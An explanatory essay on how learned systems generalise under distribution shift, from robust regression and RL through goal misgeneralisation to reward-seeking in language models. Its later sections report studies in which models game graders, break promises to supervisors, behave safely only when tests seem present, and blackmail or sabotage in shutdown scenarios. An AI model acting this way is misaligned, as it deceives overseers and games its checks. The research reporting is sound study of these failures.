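Take an invented case with two features, where the training environments shift only the first. They show that raising $X_1$ by one raises the outcome by one. The second feature has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and the outcome tends to be one higher when $X_2$ is one higher. All the data fit

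$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

For any number $c$, they fit the following model equally well:

$$Y = X_1 + c\,X_2 + (1-c)\,H + \text{noise},$$

where $H$ is a hidden quantity that equals $X_2$ as long as nothing shifts $X_2$. For instance, $X_2$ might be the number of fire engines sent to a fire, measured from its average, $H$ the size of the fire on the same scale, and $Y$ the damage. If dispatchers always match the engines to the fire, damage rises with the number of engines even if each engine reduces it, which is the case $c = -1$.

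Now suppose the city sends $a$ extra engines to every fire, so that $X_2 = H + a$. A predictor of the form $X_1 + bX_2$ has an expected squared error of

$$(1-b)^2 + (c-b)^2 a^2 + 1,$$

where the final 1 is the variance of the noise. The engineer does not know $c$, but is confident that it lies between −1 and 1. For any $b$ above zero, the worst compatible model is then $c = -1$. The table gives the resulting worst-case errors.

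| Coefficient $b$ on the second feature | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares, anchor regression) | **1.00** | 2.00 | 5.00 | 17.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | **1.80** | 3.72 | 11.40 |
| 0 (ignore the second feature) | 2.00 | 2.25 | **3.00** | **6.00** |

The best coefficient falls from 1 to 0 as the possible shift grows from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for larger shifts. Anchor regression uses a coefficient of 1 at every setting of $\gamma$, because it penalises only differences between environments and the second feature produced none. It therefore does no better here than least squares.

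The general formula has the same form. Let $R$ contain the new directions, $\gamma'$ the squared size of the shifts along them, and $C_{\ker}$ the largest possible size of the undetermined effects. New directions then add

$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \lVert R^{\top}\beta \rVert\big)^2$$

to the robust risk from familiar shifts. The engineer controls only $\lVert R^{\top}\beta \rVert$, the weight that the predictor gives to the new directions. Even with that weight at zero, the risk grows in proportion to $\gamma'$. For familiar shifts, by contrast, the best achievable risk levels off as the shifts get larger. Kostin and colleagues prove that anchor regression is optimal in the limit of very small new shifts, and that for large ones the best predictor gives the new directions no weight at all.

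If the milder model is true, the cautious choice of ignoring the second feature can lead to a much larger error. With $c = 1$, least squares would have an error of 1 at any shift, while the predictor that ignores the second feature would have an error of 6 at a shift of 2.

### Predicting gene activity after an unfamiliar change

Kostin and colleagues tested their method on measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells, some of which had one gene suppressed. They picked 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells, and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly related to it. Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. There was one training set for each predictor of each of the 28 genes, or 84 in total.

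In the test data, 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the cells had one of the other two predictor genes suppressed. With no such cells, anchor regression and the related method DRIG did best. When the test data included any, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The new method had the lowest error in those tests, and its lead grew with the share of unfamiliar cells. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the suppression moved gene activity further from normal, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably.

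These data are real and need not follow the linear model, so the result is better evidence than one from a simulation designed to match the theory. But the unfamiliar change still affected a gene that the predictor measured. The theory assumes that a shift affects the outcome only through measured features and does not change $\beta^\star$, so it would not cover a change that acted on the outcome directly or altered the features' effects.

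The engineer also has to supply the limit on the undetermined effects, because no amount of training data can provide it. Kostin and colleagues set this limit, $C_{\ker}$, to 1 in this experiment. Without a limit, $c$ in the fire-engine example could be anything, and any shift above zero would make every predictor's worst-case error infinite.

### States that training never reaches

When a factor that never varied in training later changes, the policy can also reach states in which it has never had to act. A robot that never slips in simulation, for example, gets no practice at recovering from a slip. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls this the *curse of support shift*. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability.

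An example with two states proves that efficient learning can be impossible when training never reaches one of them. The policy earns one point per step in the good state and nothing in the bad one. Every training episode starts in the good state and stays there for its three steps. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state, say with probability 0.9 instead of 0.4. Two versions of this world differ only in which action this is. They produce the same observations in training because no training episode reaches the bad state.

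The uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, so the environment in use may move the policy from the good state to the bad one with probability $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, choosing the wrong action in the bad state lowers the worst-case return by $0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.4) = 0.05$ points. A learner can only guess which action is right, so in at least one of the two worlds it loses 0.025 points per episode on average. It is still guessing after a million training episodes, when its total shortfall is 25,000 points. For longer tasks, Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\rho H K$ on the total shortfall over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each.

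Even if training can reach the bad state in principle, it may do so too rarely to help much. If each step from the good state leads to the bad state with probability $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, in a 50-step task this happens about once in a quadrillion steps.

The difficulty disappears if the engineer can start the simulator in any state, as the earlier sample-size results for total variation balls assumed. In practice, the engineer can start some training runs with the robot already on its back. This requires the engineer to know which unusual states matter and the simulator to model them properly.

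Lu and colleagues also give an assumption under which ordinary training episodes are enough. There must be some state from which even the best policy has a worst-case return of zero. This holds, for example, if a fallen pole stays down and earns no more points. The worst environment in the ball then uses its extra probability to send the policy to that state, where no action can earn anything, so the learner has nothing to discover there. Apart from that, the worst case only redistributes probability among familiar next states. It can make some of them much rarer, but none more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as in training. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of training episodes needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return is

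$$\min\{H,\, 1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2 S A}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, two actions, 50 steps, $\rho = 0.1$ and an error of one point, this comes to 5 million.

The assumption suits tasks where failure is final, but it does not hold for a walking robot that can always get up and earn more reward. Recovery skills matter most for such robots, and a policy trained this way may be poor at recovering because its worst-case return does not depend on what it does in unfamiliar states.

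### Keeping several solutions

Optimising against every compatible model produces a single cautious predictor. An engineer who can run a few trials in the new environment can instead prepare several policies and see which works. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues developed this approach in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020). Their method, SMERL, needs only one training environment.

The policy receives an extra input, a number from 1 to 5, that stays fixed during an episode. A second network predicts this number from the states the policy visits. The policy gets a bonus when the number is easy to predict, which pushes its five versions, one for each number, towards different behaviour. It gets the bonus only if its ordinary return is within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best known return, so each version still has to solve the task. In a new environment, the engineer runs each version for one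 episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

The theory covers a new environment if the best policy for it earns a return within $\epsilon$ of the best possible in the training environment and produces the same movements in both. If training has found enough different solutions, one of them will be optimal in the new environment. An obstacle across the shortest path meets these conditions, because a slightly longer detour works with or without the obstacle. A weak battery generally does not, because the same commands then move the cart differently.

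The researchers trained three simulated robots (a cheetah, a walker and a hopper) and then added an obstacle, pushed a joint for a few steps or switched off some motors. In all nine combinations of robot and change, SMERL was at least as robust as the standard algorithm SAC, even when SAC also had five policies to try. In most of the tests, every method failed when the change was large. The table gives SMERL's returns for the cheetah when a force acted on one of its joints. Returns closer to zero are better.

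| Force | Policy that was best in training | Best of the five policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | **−223** |
| 500 | −670 | **−284** |
| 700 | −914 | **−770** |
| 900 | −1,283 | **−1,238** |

The policy that did best at forces of 500 and 700 had the lowest training return of the five, so an engineer who kept only the policy with the highest training return would have discarded it.

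In the new environment, up to four of the five trial episodes use a policy worse than the best one, and a bad trial may damage a real machine. The method also does nothing to direct the five solutions towards the factor that will change. They differ in the states they visit, and whether one of those differences helps with a weak motor is partly luck.

### Models that leave some things open

A simulator without friction is a false model of any real track, but a model can still be true if it leaves friction unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a theory of learning with such partial models.

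As in a robust Markov decision process, each action leads to a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and here that set is convex. The environment may follow any distribution in the set and may switch between them from round to round, even in response to the learner's earlier actions. One example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the behaviour of the people in the house can be described only by a broad set of possibilities.

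Each partial model has a *maximin value*, the highest expected reward that some action secures against every distribution in its set. Suppose a model implies only that one controller keeps the cart's pole up in at least 80 per cent of episodes at any battery level. If each success earns one point, the model's maximin value is 0.8. The learner does not know in advance which partial models are true. If this one is true, the learner's regret after $T$ episodes is $0.8\,T$ minus the points it has collected. When several models are true, the guarantee applies to each, so the learner's average reward per episode eventually approaches or exceeds the highest of their maximin values.

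For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of the order of

$$\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\, T},$$

leaving out logarithms and assuming limited total reward per episode. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Under the new one, a hundred times as many episodes reduce the average loss bound by a factor of 10, compared with about 4.6 before.

The algorithm learns in the real environment, so a factor absent from every simulator can still influence its data. But it also makes its mistakes there, and it may make many. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, the bound on total loss over $T$ episodes is $447\sqrt{T}$. If the maximum reward per episode is one point, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 200,000 or so episodes, and it guarantees an average loss of 0.1 only after about 20 million. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient,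 and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same growth in $T$.

The guarantee can only be as strong as the models. A model that leaves too much open is easily true, but its maximin value is close to zero. If the engineer claims that the controller works at any battery level and it fails below 9 volts, the claim is false and the guarantee of 0.8 no longer holds.

### Stopping when the evidence runs out

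A system can also stop if the compatible models disagree about what to do next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this for imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the expert's states in the test environment. Dashcam videos, for example, show where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel.

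The SeqRejectron algorithm keeps every candidate policy that reproduces all the actions in the training recordings. One of these policies controls the system, and a small group of the others serve as validators. The system stops at the first step where any validator would take a different action from the controlling policy.

A small group of validators is enough for the same reason that a sample of environments was enough to choose a motor. If we draw $K$ validators and one more candidate at random from the same distribution, the probability that the extra candidate disagrees with the policy in control before any validator does is at most $1/(K+1)$. A game-theoretic argument extends this to any candidate, including the expert's own policy. The system will therefore usually stop before doing something the expert would not have done. The size of the group depends on the failure rate we tolerate,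 not on the length of the task or the number of candidates.

The system should seldom stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should perform about as well as the expert until it stops. With $n$ recordings from each environment and $|\Pi|$ deterministic candidate policies, the error on both goals shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$, however different the two environments are. For a million candidates and 99 per cent confidence, the theorem limits stopping in the training environment to about 20 per cent of runs when $n$ is 10,000 and about 2 per cent when $n$ is a million. Policies that choose actions at random need more data.

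Only this one of the four approaches requires recordings from the changed environment before use, so the condition cannot be entirely new. The guarantee also sets no general limit on how often the system stops in that environment, so a car that pulled over at the start of every snowy journey would satisfy it. Goel and colleagues can limit such stops only if the two environments do not differ too much.

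In another version of the analysis, the expert takes over when the system stops. The bound then covers the cost of the whole journey, so it rules out a policy that routinely hands over control too late to avoid a crash. This version needs an expert who is ready to take over at any moment.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

An automatic stop can cause a disaster if nothing is ready to take over. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, and the official inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, reported the cause that July. Programmers had written the software by hand, so machine learning was not involved, but the failure came from a condition that no test had included.

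Ariane 5's builders reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. The unit's software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always stayed below this limit. A program that could handle larger numbers would have behaved identically on those flights, so the flight record could not reveal the fault.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down, as its designers had specified for such errors. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

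The backup could protect the rocket against a broken component, but it ran the same program as the main unit and so had the same software faults. The engineers knew the new trajectory well before the flight, but they had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on it. When investigators later ran the software on the ground with the trajectory of the lost flight, it failed in the same way.

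## Strategies that fit every training environment but not the intended goal

A learned policy can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to reach the wrong outcome, whereas Ariane's navigation unit stopped working altogether. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguishes it from a loss of capability, such as when a cart drops a long pole. For example, a delivery robot might avoid every obstacle on its way to last week's address. Goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of capability, because a competent system can get much further towards the wrong outcome.

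One method calculates the probability that a policy moving through a grid is heading for a fixed destination rather than only reacting to whatever is in front of it. When a simulated policy went straight to where the goal had been in training, the probability that it was pursuing a destination was above 99.9 per cent. For a policy that wandered because its starting point had moved, the probability was about 7 per cent. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

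### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, agents are rewarded only for collecting a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, about ten times as many as agents needed to play the harder Procgen games competently. The levels had different enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

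Success rates can hide this failure because the coin often lies on the agent's route. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13 per cent of randomly placed coins, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent that a baseline agent collected.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin had a random position. Just 2 per cent, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random only within the last fifth of each level, and the agent still learned to collect coins anywhere. But in a similar maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in one corner, and the agent kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite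 large.

The 2,000 levels mattered because "collect the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward in all the others. New enemies and obstacles make the agent more skilful, but they give it no evidence about which goal the designer intended. Like the two models of the cart's motor, the two goals fit the data from those other levels equally well. Adding environments therefore helps the agent learn the intended goal only if some of them require different actions for the two goals and reward the right ones.

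More than one unintended strategy may also fit every training environment. PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, trains one network to act and another to estimate future reward. The second network gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The first network had learned to move right and the second to value the wall, so neither had learned to seek the coin.

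### Choosing environments that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare the true goal with a *proxy goal*, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually lies. An environment is *distinguishing* if a policy can be optimal for the proxy yet fall more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the true goal. In a non-distinguishing environment, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there cannot discourage the proxy.

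Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing environments in training and $\beta$ their share in use, with all others non-distinguishing and returns between 0 and 1. Some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly then has

$$\text{average shortfall in training} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{average shortfall in use} > \beta C.$$

Suppose the cheese lies away from the corner in 1 of every 1,000 training mazes but in 900 of every 1,000 mazes in deployment, and that missing it lowers the return by more than 0.5. The corner-seeking policy then loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. If training stops once it is within 0.01 of the best average return, it may stop at this policy. The theorem proves that such a policy would meet this threshold, but it doesn't prove that training will find one.

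There is some evidence that agents learn the proxy before the intended goal. In a similar maze, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that at first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, collecting the cheese on the way if it could, so stopping training at that point would have produced an agent that pursued the proxy. It went directly to the cheese only in the final phase.

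Maximum regret doesn't depend on how often each environment occurs. The corner-seeking policy has a regret above 0.5 in some maze, and this counts in full even if only one maze in a million is like that. A policy that observes the whole maze can be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. Training that comes within 0.01 of this minimum therefore yields a policy with a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, however often each maze appears later. If the policy can't observe the whole maze, this limit rises by the smallest maximum regret any single policy can achieve.

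Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In two of them, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the corner in one world and usually on a dish in the other. In the third, it collects keys and earns rewards only for opening chests. Most training levels in the third world have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense, but the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and at 100 per cent.

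With domain randomisation, about 10 per cent of levels had to be distinguishing ones in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task, so the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. The regret-based searches, versions of Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, usually needed fewer, and all of them succeeded at 1 per cent in the corner task. The best combination, ACCEL with the exact best return for each level, was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

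These exact returns came from an algorithm that solves each maze, and most real tasks have no such algorithm. When ACCEL had to estimate the best return from the agent's past successes, it did worse than domain randomisation in the key task, probably because an agent seldom gets a high return by chance where chests are scarce. ACCEL also needs distinguishing levels, so when the training distribution contained none, it succeeded only if its random edits could create one.

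The method also needs a correct reward in the rare environments it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is correct, but acknowledge that designers may specify it badly in such cases. The right reward is obvious for cheese in a maze, but much less so for the tasks on which companies now train language models.

### When the rival goal is the reward itself

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, such as writing code. A *grader*, usually an automated process, scores each attempt. A model can earn high scores by doing what users and developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second strategy *reward-seeking*.

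Engineers can't separate reward-seeking from doing the task as intended simply by adding new tasks, as they can by moving the coin, because every new task comes with its own grader. Both strategies earn the same reward when the grader scores the task as intended, and reward-seeking earns more when the grader makes a mistake. Minimising maximum regret does not help either, because training has to measure regret by the grader's scores, and a perfect reward-seeker has no regret on that measure.

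*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to dominate, but enough variety can make up for the rarity.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model practises on 1,000 tasks, and each success raises the weight of the strategy it used by 1 per cent. A strategy that works on every task multiplies its weight by about 21,000. A trick that works on only one kind of task multiplies its weight by 145 if there are two equally common kinds, but by only 2.7 if there are ten. If the general strategy starts with a thousandth of the trick's weight, it ends up with about a seventh of the trick's weight when there are two kinds of task, but about eight times the trick's weight when there are ten.

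However, doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, and the calculation favours it over narrow tricks just as much. Reward-seeking does better than the intended strategy only when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader is wrong on 5 per cent of the 1,000 tasks, reward-seeking has 50 more successes and gains on the intended strategy by a factor of only 1.6. Over 10,000 tasks with the same error rate, the factor is 145. The starting weights also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, as one would expect if training can strengthen only the strategies that a model already tries.

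Researchers need measurements to check such calculations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for this, called *trait selection decomposition*. It quantifies the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

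### Do models side with their grader?

Højmark and colleagues devised a test that separates the grader's preferences from everyone else's. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python while users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that graders reward in its documents, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards.

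The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested. Comparing two opposite copies also matters, since a single copy might use a certain kind of loop more often only because it had just read a lot about such loops.

They applied the method to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without the tool. The documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewards. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

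| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | **78 points** |

Across 14 coding tests with harmless differences in style, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, though not equally in every test. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The results on broken promises are better evidence of a difference than of absolute rates. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

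The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. A fourth model, which other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

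The o3 results support the view that long training of this kind can produce reward-seeking. They are weaker evidence about the effect of task variety, because the stages differ in how long the model had trained and nobody varied the number of task types. They also come from one run without safety training, so released models may behave differently.

Ordinary performance scores may not reveal that a model has learned such a strategy. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models in four test environments learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only in test-like situations. In some cases, performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

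Reward-seeking may also appear only in situations that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's language model, Claude, on the worst training environments they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks, but it was as reliable as the normal version at refusing to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers added a visible grader and told the model that it would be graded, they could get it to help with such requests.

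### What carries over to new situations

Work on Claude also provides the clearest comparison of training close to a test with training far from it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example responses.

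| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | **3 million** | about 1% |

The advice examples look much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, but they worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. They also gave the best overall result in a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained on test-like dilemmas, shows the same weakness. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved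 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The content of the advice examples mattered as well as their distance from the test. As the last step in preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no added training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

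Kutasov and colleagues also varied the training environments. They took conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, left the request unchanged, and added descriptions of software tools the model never needed, along with more varied instructions. Mixing in these versions made reinforcement learning reduce harmful actions in the tests faster, by a small but significant amount.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. According to the news site The Decoder, adding a small share of this training improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks. The researchers also held out whole subject areas from training. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and cheating, and training without health or science improved results on health tests.

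In a study led by Chloe Li, the documents a model was trained on first changed what it learned from identical examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes how the researchers trained two copies of a model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy went on to take pro-American positions on policy, while the second favored affordable art and fashion. Adding more cheese examples that fit both explanations would not have shown which one was intended, however many were added.

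The same approach lowered the rate of harmful actions in shutdown scenarios from 54 to 7 per cent for one openly available model and from 68 to 5 per cent for another. The researchers have not yet tested whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning.

### The case for variety and the case against it

Supporters of broader training can point out that moving the coin in a few levels, adding unused tools to conversations and training on ethical advice all improved behaviour in situations outside the training set. Training on a narrow range of tasks also lets a model succeed with tricks that fail elsewhere.

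The opposing argument is that varied training environments remove only the shortcuts that fail in at least one of them. Pleasing the grader works in all of them, so adding environments doesn't remove this strategy and may make it more common as narrower tricks stop working. The o3 results and the experiment with bad environments give this concern empirical support. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader rewards in that setting.

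The two arguments are compatible because they concern different unintended goals. Varied training environments should help against goals that some environment can expose and a correct reward can discourage. It seems more useful against reward-seeking to correct the graders' mistakes and to improve the starting model, as the cheese experiment suggests. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

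Unlike Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with CoinRun levels, none of these language-model experiments changes only the number of environments. A direct test of whether variety favours reward-seeking would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with equally reliable graders. Researchers could then measure how strongly each copy follows its grader, and how well each serves users on kinds of task not used to train any of them.
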